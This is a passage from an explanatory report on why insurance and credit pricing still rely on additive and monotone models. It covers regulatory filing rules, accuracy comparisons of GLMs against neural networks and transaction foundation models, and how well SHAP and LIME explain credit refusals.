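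Regulators have since adapted the list. NAIC's *Adaptation of the GLM Information Items* (2021) reworked it for random forests. By April 2024 there were separate appendices for additive models and tree-based models, which Kloese, Yu and Perez presented to regulators in *Non-GLM Model Documentation* (2024). The preparation of questions about trees suggests that insurers could file models other than GLMs.

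A state can also ask NAIC staff for a technical review of a filed model. According to the NAIC (2025), the staff do not recommend whether to accept the model or analyse whether it correlates with unlawful characteristics or affects groups unequally, leaving those judgments to the state.

In *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, the insurers' association NAMIC objected that a draft of the guidance told regulators to require "causation/intuitiveness" for every rating factor. The think tank R Street complained in 2019 that the draft went beyond states' existing reviews of GLM filings. If a reviewer asks why a factor should affect losses, an insurer can answer more easily for one row of a table than for a split deep inside hundreds of trees.

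Even the GLM has not always seemed transparent. A columnist in Rough Notes' *Actuaries at Play* described "GLM" as "the letters printed on the outside of a proverbial black box". Anyone can read the finished factors, but a reviewer needs statistical training to judge how the insurer estimated them.

The NAIC's more recent work concerns how insurers manage AI. Its model bulletin of December 2023 expects them to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems. In March 2026, regulators in 12 states began to pilot an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). They use it in examinations of insurers' conduct and finances (NAIC, 2026), and can follow general questions with more detailed ones. Use of the tool is optional (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, 2025).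 It helps regulators learn how an insurer uses and controls AI, but does not prescribe a kind of pricing model.

### How to read the accuracy tests

Actuaries compare frequency models by Poisson deviance, for which lower is better. For a policy with y claims and a prediction of λ, it is

2 × [y·ln(y ÷ λ) − (y − λ)],

where the first term is zero if there were no claims. With a prediction of 0.10, a policy without a claim scores 0.20 and one with a single claim scores 2.81.

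Most of the deviance comes from chance. If every driver's true claim rate were 0.10 and the model predicted exactly that, the average deviance would still be about 0.47. A 1% reduction in deviance is therefore more than 1% of the reduction a model could possibly achieve.

*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) compares several models on the French data, with 610,206 policies for training and 67,801 for testing. The last column of the table below shows each model's gain over a single flat rate as a share of the best model's gain.

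| Model | Test deviance × 100 | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 25.445 | 0% |
| GLM | 24.102 | 76% |
| Generalized additive model | 23.956 | 84% |
| Ordinary neural networks, averaged | 23.783 | 93% |
| Pairwise networks, averaged | 23.667 | 100% |

The GLM's deviance is 1.8% above the best. Curves recover about a third of that gap, and the rest needs interactions.

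The winning model is itself constrained. On the log scale it is a sum of 45 terms, 9 for single inputs and 36 for pairs, so no three inputs can interact freely. It did slightly better than an average of Transformer networks (23.711), which have no such limit. On this dataset, an insurer that gave up strict additivity would have had little reason to model interactions beyond pairs. The dataset has only nine inputs, so the result may not carry over to insurers that collect many more.

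Richman used a private motor portfolio with about four million training records. Trained on only 5% of them, the GLM did better than an ordinary neural network (deviance of 0.29343 against 0.29424, where lower is better). Trained on all of them, it did worse (0.29200 against 0.29058), and the best network, with 32 million parameters, reached 0.28885, 1.1% below the GLM. Increasing the training data from three million records to four million lowered the GLM's deviance by 0.00004 and that of the best network family in the main comparison by 0.00037. The accuracy lost to additivity grew with the data, as it did on the public leaderboards. Richman did not test boosted trees.

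Results for boosted trees depend heavily on tuning. Deprez and colleagues found XGBoost far behind the GLM on the French data (0.344 against 0.296), but they used fixed settings from an earlier study. Holvoet and colleagues tuned their boosted trees, which outperformed the GLM on French data. XGBoost's large deficit in the first comparison therefore probably comes from its settings.

Deprez and colleagues were mainly testing the foundation model TabPFN. It predicted claim frequency less well than the GLM in both the French and the Belgian data. A GLM assumes that half a year of cover leads to half as many claims, whereas TabPFN has no way to impose this relationship and must learn it from the data. TabPFN was competitive on claim severity, where data are scarcer.

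Holvoet and colleagues found that an ordinary neural network did not improve on a carefully built GLM in data from four countries. A combination of boosted trees and a neural network had the lowest frequency deviance on all four datasets. The GLM was about as good on the Norwegian dataset, which has only four inputs, and the researchers judged it sufficient there.

### Combining a GLM with a network

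A combined actuarial neural network keeps the GLM and trains a network to correct it. In its simplest form,

prediction = GLM prediction × e^(network output).

If the GLM predicts 0.0915 claims for the young driver and the network's output is 0.10, the combined prediction is 0.0915 × 1.105, or 0.101. The network's correction can depend on all the inputs together, so the combined model is no longer additive and cannot be written as a table of factors.

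An insurer can instead use a neural network correction to find what its GLM is missing. The network initially leaves the GLM's predictions unchanged, so any improvement during training comes from structure that the GLM lacks. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) uses this approach to find missing interactions, which an actuary can then add to the GLM.

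Holvoet and colleagues go further and turn the whole combined model back into a GLM:

1. Vary one input or pair of inputs, and record the complex model's average prediction at each value.
2. Group values with similar averages into bins.
3. Fit GLMs to the binned data, and keep the one with the best balance between fit and number of factors.

On the French data, the new GLM had nine interactions and a deviance of 0.2738, compared with 0.2761 for a GLM built the usual way. On the Australian and Belgian data, the gains were 0.3% and 0.1%, too small to distinguish from chance.

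The new GLM also doesn't fully reproduce the complex model's predictions. For a low-risk French driver, the complex model predicted 0.021 claims a year and the GLM 0.020. For a high-risk 72-year-old in Corsica, they predicted 0.519 and 0.361. At $2,000 a claim, the expected costs would be $1,038 and $722, so the choice of model can lead to quite different prices for unusual customers.

LocalGLMnet takes another route. It looks like a GLM, but a neural network chooses the coefficients separately for each policy:

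ln(prediction) = b + β₁(x)·x₁ + β₂(x)·x₂ + …

Because each coefficient β depends on all the inputs, two drivers can face different charges for the same car. An insurer can list the contributions to a single quote, but no fixed table of charges applies to every driver. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) reports that some contributions in such a model combined up to eight inputs.

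They mainly studied the EBM. With a log link, each step in its curves becomes a factor and each pair term becomes a two-way table. The software can also force a curve to be monotone. They tested the EBM on car insurance data from Addactis, the company where two of them work.

| Model | Frequency deviance | Severity deviance |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.3339 | 0.7364 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.3337 | 0.7356 |
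| EBM with pairs | 0.3336 | 0.7318 |
| XGBoost | 0.3338 | 0.7332 |
| LocalGLMnet | 0.3345 | 0.7340 |
| GAMboost | 0.3303 | 0.7353 |

The EBM with pairs had the lowest severity deviance, 0.6% below the GLM. GAMboost, a boosting method whose trees could combine several inputs, had the lowest frequency deviance by about 1%. The GLM used the EBM's bins, so it would be expected to perform similarly, and an ordinary GLM might have done worse. The frequency test used only a tenth of the available records.

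### Where insurers use less constrained models

Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Law Week Colorado that insurers use AI for underwriting, pricing, claims evaluation and fraud detection (*Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*). He did not say what kinds of model they use, so "pricing" could mean anything from an unconstrained network that sets the premium to a tool that suggests new factors.

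Fraud detection is a likely place for unconstrained models, because a fraud score can select claims for an employee to examine without appearing in a price table. Researchers have also used boosted trees on telematics data (records of how a customer drives) and have turned images into inputs for GLMs. Those studies show that the methods work on real data, but not how many insurers have adopted them.

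A complex model can also supply the inputs to a simple pricing formula. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) feeds numbers produced by a language model into an ordinary Poisson GLM. The inputs are hard to interpret even though the formula is readable, as with the neural signals in Google's ranking formula, so a regulator could check the arithmetic without learning what the insurer charges for.

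### Do filing rules explain the survival of additive prices?

Filing rules give US insurers a reason to prefer a rating table. Regulators' first checklist was for GLMs, and an insurer that filed another kind of model could expect less familiar questions. But insurers also favour GLMs where no such rules exist. EU law generally stops member states from requiring advance approval of premium scales, yet Belgian and French researchers are among those who describe GLMs as standard.

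Britain's Financial Conduct Authority regulates pricing outcomes and does not require prior approval either. Since January 2022, it has banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new ones. An insurer could meet that rule with an unconstrained network. A survey of the models behind British motor quotes would therefore be a better test than anything in the US record.

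European insurers also face pressure to explain their prices. Krúpová and colleagues point to data protection law and the duty to justify differences in premiums. The European evidence therefore counts against prior approval as the whole explanation, but not against regulation more broadly.

Older software is also a plausible explanation. Holvoet and colleagues value their rebuilt GLM partly because insurers can easily deploy a price table. Deprez and colleagues consider boosted trees fast enough for online quotes, so speed alone would not rule them out, though it does count against TabPFN. An insurer whose quoting system accepts only tables would have to replace that system before it could use either model.

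Training and habit are harder to test as explanations. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, write that actuaries have been slow to adopt deep learning for pricing because they often see it as a black box. They propose an additive network with pairwise interaction terms and optional monotonicity constraints, which suggests they expect actuaries to keep wanting readable effects. But actuaries may distrust black boxes because of their training or because a regulator or manager will ask questions.

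Small gains in accuracy explain only part of the pattern. According to the language-model study, a 1% reduction in deviance could be substantial across a large portfolio, and competition can magnify the effect. Suppose an insurer charges $300 per policy to two equally large groups whose true costs per policy are $250 and $350. A rival that can tell the groups apart will offer the first a lower price, leaving the insurer with the second group and a $50 loss on each policy.

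Insurers' ability to copy a network's discoveries into a GLM probably matters more. An insurer that finds the difference with a network can add one factor for it to the GLM and keep its existing table, software and filing. The remaining benefit of an unconstrained price is therefore smaller than the raw accuracy tests imply. Filing rules reinforce the choice to keep a GLM, which many insurers would have made anyway.

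Comparing US states could test this, since some require regulators to approve rates and others only require insurers to file them. If insurers used less constrained models in the more permissive states, that would suggest the rules matter more. The comparison would have to allow for companies that run one pricing system nationwide, because the strictest state could determine the model they use everywhere.

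## Why were constraints hard to carry over to text, images and event histories?

A monotonicity constraint needs an input with a stable meaning and a known direction, such as income. Pixels, words and the numbers inside a neural network have no such direction, so developers have nothing to constrain. Unconstrained networks can learn directly from pixels and words, and often improve with more data and computing power. Since 2025, banks and payment companies have reported using these networks on customers' transaction histories. Developers can still constrain the last step of such a model, but the guarantee then covers the features the network has learned, not the raw data.

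### One borrower described in two ways

A lender might describe a borrower by ten named columns.

| Column | Value | As it rises, the credit score should |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,200 | Never fall |
| Savings | $1,500 | Never fall |
| Years in current job | 3 | Never fall |
| Years since first credit account | 8 | Never fall |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | Never rise |
| Days overdrawn in the past year | 12 | Never rise |
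| Debt payments as a share of income | 35% | Never rise |
| Credit applications in six months | 2 | Never rise |
| Number of open accounts | 5 | No clear direction |
| Age | 41 | No clear direction |

A developer can constrain eight of these columns. The bank may also hold the same person's last 2,000 transactions, including these four.

| Date | Amount | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | +$2,100 | ACME PAYROLL |
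| 2 March | −$60 | CORNER GROCERY |
| 2 March | −$60 | LUCKY STAR CASINO |
| 3 March | −$300 | CARD PAYMENT THANK YOU |

An extra $20 on the casino payment would probably be a bad sign, but on the card repayment it would be a good one, and on groceries it would mean little. No single rule about payment size is right for all three. A rule about a position in the list doesn't work either, because the 1,200th entry may be a salary payment for one customer and a sandwich purchase for another. Changing "grocery" to "casino" is neither an increase nor a decrease, so a rule about size can't cover it.

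The bank could still require that a larger salary deposit never lowers the score, but it must first identify which deposits are salaries. If it uses a fixed list of employers, it can add up the matching deposits, which recreates the income column. If it uses a neural network, the rule depends on the network identifying salaries correctly, and nobody has proved that it does.

### Pixels, words and learned coordinates

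Wang and Gupta acknowledge that monotonicity constraints do not directly apply to addresses, photos or voice signals. *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) also notes that it would be hard to impose an appropriate order on image data.

Even a feature as simple as an edge between two neighbouring pixels can't be detected by a monotone or an additive model. The pixels form an edge if one is bright and the other dark. Brightening the left pixel creates an edge if the right one is dark and removes it if the right one is bright, so the detector can't be monotone. An additive model must give the two cases with an edge the same total score as the two cases without one, so it can't score both edge cases higher. Adding a term for the pair would solve this for two pixels, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and therefore about 11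 billion pairs. In text, the effect of a word also depends on the words around it. For example, "late" is a bad sign in "always late" and a good one in "never late".

Neural networks turn text, images and event histories into lists of learned numbers, or coordinates. The sign of each coordinate is arbitrary, because a developer can reverse it, along with the sign of every weight the next layer applies to it, without changing any prediction. A rule that the score must rise with coordinate 37 therefore can't be interpreted as a rule about borrowers until someone establishes what that coordinate measures.

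### What unconstrained networks offered

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network with about 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. The network learned its own features from the pixels. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The hand-designed systems it displaced weren't certifiable either.

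Learned features have since become useful in lending. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model built at the Latin American digital bank Nubank. It is partly a transformer, a neural network in which each item in a sequence can draw information from others. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token (a small unit of data, such as a word or an amount range) in customers' histories, using about 500 billion tokens. They then train it further to predict defaults, together with a second network that receives 291 columns of ordinary tabular data.

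On a test of credit default, nuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher than the bank's LightGBM model, which used only the columns. A gain of that size would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81 and earn the invented lender with $800 million in loans about $1 million a year. Some of the columns already summarized transactions, so the gain came from learning better summaries, not from a new source of data.

The columns still mattered. In a smaller experiment, removing them lowered the AUC by 2.83%, while removing the transaction histories lowered it by 0.96%. The transformer in that experiment could fit only about 81 transactions into its input. At the same number of tokens per transaction, the borrower's 2,000 transactions would take up about 25,000 tokens, twelve times the full model's limit.

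Unconstrained networks can also improve as they grow. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 24 billion events from 26 million users of the British financial company Revolut. The table shows these models' gains over the company's existing ones. Precision-recall area is the measure that fell sharply for the Polish companies under monotonicity constraints, and F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one measure.

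| Parameters | Credit scoring, AUC | Credit scoring, precision-recall area | Spotting recurring payments, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | +6.2% | +70.3% | +5.2% |
| 100 million | +10.1% | +98.0% | +5.8% |
| 1 billion | +12.4% | +130.2% | +5.6% |

Size helped a lot with credit scoring but hardly at all with recurring payments, a difference that *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, also notes. Revolut's credit results are harder to interpret than Nubank's because Revolut did not publish the absolute scores. Without them, readers can't tell whether the 12.4% gain was over a strong model, which would be impressive, or over a weak one.

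Another advantage is that a pretrained model can reuse patterns learned elsewhere. A new business normally has to accumulate its own confirmed fraud cases before it can train a detector, and these arrive slowly, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026). *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse at the payment company Ant International, whose Hong Kong business had only 732 positive training examples. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained model caught 27.75% of all risky payments in the 0.5% it scored highest. The same network without pretraining caught 10.41%, even with all the labels.

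### How far banks and payment companies have gone

| Company | Main published result | Status when published |
|---|---|---|
| Nubank | AUC for credit default up 1.25% | Used for credit decisions on over 100 million customers |
| Revolut | AUC for credit scoring up 12.4% | Results on past data only |
| Stripe | Detection of one type of card fraud up from 59% to 97% | In use |
| Ant International | Losses down 37.88% in a live test | In use |
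| Visa | Results on past data | Working towards full use |
| Mastercard | Better than standard methods, without figures | In development |

Stripe's figures are for attacks on large businesses by card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers. Stripe announced the result in May 2025 as a 64% improvement, and CryptoSlate's *Stripe unveils AI foundation model for payments and deeper stablecoin integration* reported the two detection rates behind it. The Stack quotes Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, as saying that success was not obvious in advance, because payments have fewer distinct tokens than language and less grammar-like structure.

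Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (2025), still faced parallel testing and regulatory review. Flinter (2026) reports in *Meet Mastercard’s new generative AI model* that Mastercard plans to combine its new model with existing ones and hopes it will eventually replace many of the thousands of models it maintains.

Ant's evidence is the strongest because the company assigned payments at random to the new model, boosted trees or an older neural network. In the second stage of the test, when each model made real decisions, the new model's rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 28% lower than the boosted trees' rate, or 26% lower after adjusting for dates. Both figures are smaller than the headline reduction but still large. The new model also had access to payment histories and links between users, which trees can use only as summaries, so the test doesn't show how much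 of the reduction came from the type of model and how much from the extra information.

Most of these results concern fraud, where constrained models were never as established as in credit scoring. Nubank's nuFormer is the clearest example of an unconstrained network applied to credit scoring. It passes numerical columns through periodic functions, which rise and fall, so its architecture doesn't guarantee that the prediction moves in one direction as a column increases, even for income. The US rules on explaining credit refusals don't apply in Nubank's or Revolut's main markets, so the results don't show that US lenders would make the same choice. Nubank also didn't compare nuFormer with a version that had monotone columns.

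### Predicting from a table placed in the context

Tabular foundation models bring pretraining to ordinary columns. TabPFN, the best-known family, works as follows:

1. Developers generate millions of artificial tables, each from a different random rule that links the columns to an outcome.
2. They hide the outcomes of some rows and train a transformer to predict them from the rest of the table.
3. A lender gives the finished transformer its own table of past loans together with a new applicant's row. The model returns a prediction without any further training.

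A TabPFN-style model uses the lender's table as context, much as a language model uses earlier text. Its prediction approximates an average over many possible rules, giving more weight to rules that fit the table better (*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, 2026). The model is a function Φ(D, x) of the table D and the applicant's row x, in the notation of *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026), whereas an ordinary trained model is a function f(x) of the row alone.

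This removes the work of training a model for each dataset but makes predictions take more computation. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that the computation needed to compare rows grows with the square of their number, so ten times as many past loans need about a hundred times as much. *TabPFN-3.5* reduces the problem by processing the table once and storing the result, after which it can score new rows in under a second. It handles up to a million rows, up from 1,000 in the first TabPFN.

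These models now lead the public accuracy rankings, but TabPFN-3.5 still trailed carefully tuned conventional networks on large tables and in tests on data from later periods. The rankings don't measure how many lenders or insurers use these models.

The columns here have names and expected directions of effect, but a guarantee is still hard to obtain. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, far too many for the solvers that check small networks. A proof for one table would also stop applying once the lender added last month's loans to it. Developers could generate the artificial training tables only from monotone rules, which would probably make violations rarer but wouldn't prove that there are none.

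One design avoids the problem by using the foundation model only to build a simpler model. GAMformer takes in a table and returns the shape functions of an additive model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The resulting model is additive in the original columns, so a lender can check each curve's direction as with any other additive model.

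### Guarantees that start after the learned features

A developer can also constrain only the final step of a network, the function f that turns the learned features h(x) into the prediction f(h(x)). If f is monotone, raising a feature never lowers the prediction. But raising an input in x could still lower it unless h is monotone too.

Miftachov and colleagues constrain the final step differently. Their model, KernelICL, predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes. If the three past borrowers most similar to an applicant have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first defaulted, the predicted risk is 50%. The lender can look up all three. On 55 datasets, KernelICL was about as accurate as existing tabular foundation models. But a neural network determines which borrowers count as similar, so a higher income could move an applicant closer to someone who defaulted and raise the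 predicted risk.

A concept bottleneck gives the learned features names that people can understand. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes two parts, an encoder that predicts named concepts from the input and a head that predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. An insurer could use one to estimate repair costs from photographs. The encoder might rate "broken headlight" from 0 to 1, and the head might estimate the cost as $400 plus $1,000 times that rating, so a higher rating never lowers the estimate.

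Suppose the encoder rates a cracked headlight at 0.8 and a smashed one, partly in shadow, at 0.5, and the head turns these ratings into estimates of $1,200 and $900. The head is monotone, but the car with more damage gets the lower estimate.

The concept names can also mislead. The encoder may use small differences in a rating, such as 0.62 instead of 0.64, to pass on other useful information, such as the make of the car. This is known as leakage. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), it can happen to a lesser degree even if every concept is 0 or 1. A guarantee about the "broken headlight" rating is then no longer a guarantee about headlights. Not everyone considers leakage a fault, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests.

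Cotter, Gupta and colleagues at Google tried to bring constraints closer to the raw data. Their 2019 paper, *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, extended constraints to inputs of varying length and to categories with very many values. The constrained models were about as accurate as deep neural networks, which shows that some text-like data can support a guarantee without much loss of accuracy. A simple way to constrain a word's effect is to replace the word with a number, such as the average rating of past reviews that contain it. But the guarantee then applies only to the number. If reviews containing "great" have a lower average rating than those containing "fine", switching from "fine" to "great" can still lower the prediction.

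A lender could combine the two kinds of data by adding a monotone score for the columns to an unconstrained score for the transactions. This would guarantee that a higher value in the income column never lowers the total if the transactions stay the same. But a raise also makes the borrower's deposits larger. If it adds 10 points to the column score and the larger deposits take 25 points off the transaction score, the total falls by 15 points. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the transactions changed.

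### Was it the bitter lesson or the hardware?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A monotonicity constraint builds in human knowledge, so its absence from image models seems to fit his argument.

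The argument is weaker for columns whose effect has a known direction, because a true constraint does little harm even when data are plentiful. It is stronger for additivity and for false constraints. More computation also didn't always help. Adding layers didn't improve Airbnb's network, which already had named inputs, and at Nubank the hand-made columns alone beat the transformer alone.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better. Graphics processors multiply large matrices quickly, which suits ordinary neural networks. Lattices were at a disadvantage because they need table look-ups and repeated corrections to keep their values in order.

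A network with non-negative weights uses the same matrix multiplications as an ordinary one, but it still provides no way to decide whether a brighter pixel should raise or lower the output. The growth of lattices with the number of inputs wasn't the decisive obstacle. In 2020, TensorFlow's release notes announced an experimental lattice layer whose time and memory grow only linearly with that number. Better hardware could have made lattices more competitive on tabular data, but it wouldn't have helped determine which direction of effect to require for each pixel.

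### Benchmarks and labour

ImageNet ranked entries by their errors, and tabular leaderboards rank models by accuracy and sometimes running time. A researcher whose model came fifth would get no credit for proving it monotonic. This probably drew research away from constrained models. Public rankings can't explain why companies adopted transaction models, since Ant measured the money it lost and Nubank measured the customers who fell behind on payments. Those measures don't include guarantees either, but they show that the gains extended beyond public benchmarks.

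Choosing constraints seems to take too little work to be a main cause. If an expert needed 20 minutes to decide the direction of each of Nubank's 291 columns, the job would take 97 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. Other models would require more of this work only for columns that differed.

Designing the columns takes much longer. In NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models*, Tadas Kriščiūnas, Revolut's head of group credit data science, says the company went from spending weeks or even months on this to no time at all. NVIDIA sells the processors for such models and helped build Revolut's, so it has an interest in the claim. Still, if companies stop making named columns to save this work, they also lose the inputs they could have constrained, and can lose a guarantee without ever deciding that it isn't worth having.

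### What happened to TensorFlow Lattice

Google published TensorFlow Lattice in 2017. As of October 2025, the software directory Ecosyste.ms listed the last code push as July 30, 2024, and Google had not formally archived the project. The last listed release, 2.1.1, only fixed bugs. The release before it moved the library to tf_keras, which Keras describes as based on a legacy codebase. The main version is now Keras 3.

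In March 2026, Google limited future work on TensorFlow itself to fixes, compatibility updates and critical bug fixes from outside contributors. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) lists ten related libraries that this commitment covers, and TensorFlow Lattice isn't one of them.

The library still had users. Ecosyste.ms recorded 88,096 downloads in one month of 2025, though many such downloads can come from automated systems.

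William Bakst, who had worked on lattice research, started a successor for PyTorch, the framework that many researchers now prefer. Ecosyste.ms lists the successor's last code push as May 10, 2024. It had 34 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 519 for the original, and its introduction still listed one of its three main features as coming "soon".

Poor upkeep of lattice libraries matters more to a team that wants to attach a monotone part to a transformer than to a lender that can use boosted trees. XGBoost and LightGBM both support monotone boosted trees, but these don't supply the gradients needed to train them together with a transformer, which is why Nubank replaced its trees with a neural network. A team that needs joint training would have to adapt an ageing lattice library or write the monotone part itself. Poor upkeep doesn't explain why advertising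 and recommendation systems moved to unconstrained networks, because they had largely done so by 2019, before upkeep declined.

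## What did companies accept in place of a guarantee?

Lenders with unconstrained models rely mainly on explanations computed after training, tests before release, and monitoring in use. Good explanation tools can identify inputs that contributed to a refusal, and tests catch many common faults. But none of these methods proves which way a score will move when an input changes. Large US banks often combine these methods with constraints, so the methods have only partly replaced the guarantee.

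### How SHAP divides up a score

Credit scoring researchers mostly study two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). SHAP adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between an applicant's score and that of a chosen reference applicant.

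Write v(S) for the score when the inputs in group S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. This is the average change in the score from switching input i to the applicant's value, over every order in which one could switch the inputs.

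The two-tree loan model, for example, gave 570 points to an applicant with an income of $65,000 and two missed payments. A reference applicant with an income of $50,000 and no missed payments scores 670.

| Inputs with the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 670 |
| Income only | 670 |
| Missed payments only | 620 |
| Both | 570 |

Two inputs allow two orders, each with a weight of ½:

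- income: ½ × (670 − 670) + ½ × (570 − 620) = −25
- missed payments: ½ × (620 − 670) + ½ × (570 − 670) = −75

The shares sum to −100, the gap between the two scores. They always sum to the gap because every order starts at the reference and ends at the applicant.

The −25 for income doesn't mean that a raise would leave the score unchanged or that a pay cut to $55,000 would get the loan approved.

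The shares also depend on the reference. Compared with someone who earns $35,000 and has no missed payments (630 points), the same applicant gets +15 for income and −75 for missed payments. Income now looks like a strength, although earning $10,000 less would still get this person the loan.

With a monotone model, SHAP gives consistent signs if the reference has the best value of every input. No share can then be positive, because every term compares the applicant's value with one at least as good. The size of a share can still mislead. For the applicant whose card use, missed payment and short credit history lowered a monotone score from 700 to 600, SHAP assigns −40, −30 and −30 respectively, but fixing card use alone would add only 20 points.

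### Lenders that adopted SHAP

An exact calculation needs the score for every group of inputs, and 30 inputs form about a billion groups. A version called Tree SHAP avoids this for tree models by using their structure. Other versions estimate the average from a random sample.

Affirm, a US company that lends to shoppers at the checkout, built its own software, Shparkley, to estimate Shapley values. Its employees Marsh and Joseph (2020) wrote in *Shparkley* that these values had found little practical use in industry because they took so long to compute. The software estimates them by random sampling and spreads the work across many computers. It works with any type of model, according to Affirm's *Scaling Shapley Value computation using Spark*.

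Affirm scores each purchase separately, using credit reports, its own repayment records and details of the purchase. Affirm's president, Michalek, writes in *Affirm's underwriting approach and advantage* that the company has lent over $100 billion to more than 50 million people and that a team monitors and adjusts its credit strategies around the clock. An Affirm job notice copied by Remotivated lists experience with models such as boosted trees. These documents don't show whether Affirm constrains its trees. They show that Affirm invested in post hoc explanation, but not that it gave up a guarantee to do so.

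Upstart, an online lender, acknowledges in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* that its models may treat high balances as a risk for most applicants and low balances as a risk for a particular one. It adds up the SHAP values of similar inputs to choose the main reasons to give in a notice. It then calculates a "D-score" for how well the applicant's data fit a phrase such as "balances too high", and changes the phrase if they fit badly. This prevents Upstart from telling someone with low balances that they are too high. As Upstart describes it, however, the D-score doesn't measure whether lower balances would have raised the model's score for the applicant.

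A company could also build the constraint into the model. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from the software company Intuit that scores small businesses using XGBoost with monotonicity constraints. The model beat a scorecard by 7% on the K-S statistic, which measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones.

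### Do the tools find the right inputs?

LIME explains an applicant's score by creating similar artificial applicants, scoring them with the model, and fitting a simple, usually linear, formula to the results. The artificial applicants closest to the real one get the most weight in the fit. The formula's slopes serve as the explanation.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the US nonprofit FinRegLab, is the most detailed independent test of both methods in lending. For each of 3,000 refused credit card applicants, nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, each listed four inputs behind the refusal. The researchers chose the applicants at random from those with a default risk above 10% according to one XGBoost model, so another model in the study could have approved some of them.

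Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. They looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs had driven the refusal, the model should usually refuse the match too. They also changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and counted how many people the model would then approve.

| Method | Complex models: matches approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: matches approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
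|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Lower is better for the matches. On complex models, SHAP clearly found relevant inputs, while LIME did little better than chance. Tools that ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign did worse. They could name an input that had helped the applicant.

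Changing the four inputs named by even the best tool would have reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals. Blattner and Spiess attribute this partly to models that spread small effects over hundreds of inputs. For the same applicant and complex model, two SHAP tools of the better kind agreed on only 1.8 of the four inputs on average, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Grouping similar inputs, such as several measures of late payment, raised these figures to 2.1 and 1.3.

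The study tested whether a tool finds the inputs that a model uses, not whether the model uses them sensibly. In the two-tree example, a tool that named income as a cause of the refusal would pass this test completely, but the model would still have its fault. The study also did not include a comparison with models that are readable from the start.

### Equifax's comparison

In 2021 Equifax, which sells the monotone network NeuroDecision, published *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, which does address the direction of effects. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues trained a constrained and an unconstrained network on data from 200,000 consumers, using the same 56 inputs, to predict serious arrears on subprime car loans. In the unconstrained network, a larger amount past due raised the score.

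They report that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reasons differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order. This is their most striking figure, but it is weaker evidence. Two sensible models with 56 inputs would also rarely list the same reasons in the same order, and good SHAP tools often disagree about a single model, so the difference doesn't show that NeuroDecision's reasons are right.

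Equifax also tested a proxy model, a simple logistic regression that stands in for a network when the lender needs reasons. For consumers the network scored at 400, the proxy's scores ranged from 348 to 563. For 95% of consumers, the proxy's reasons or their order did not match the network's. This result is more damaging because the proxy was supposed to explain that network.

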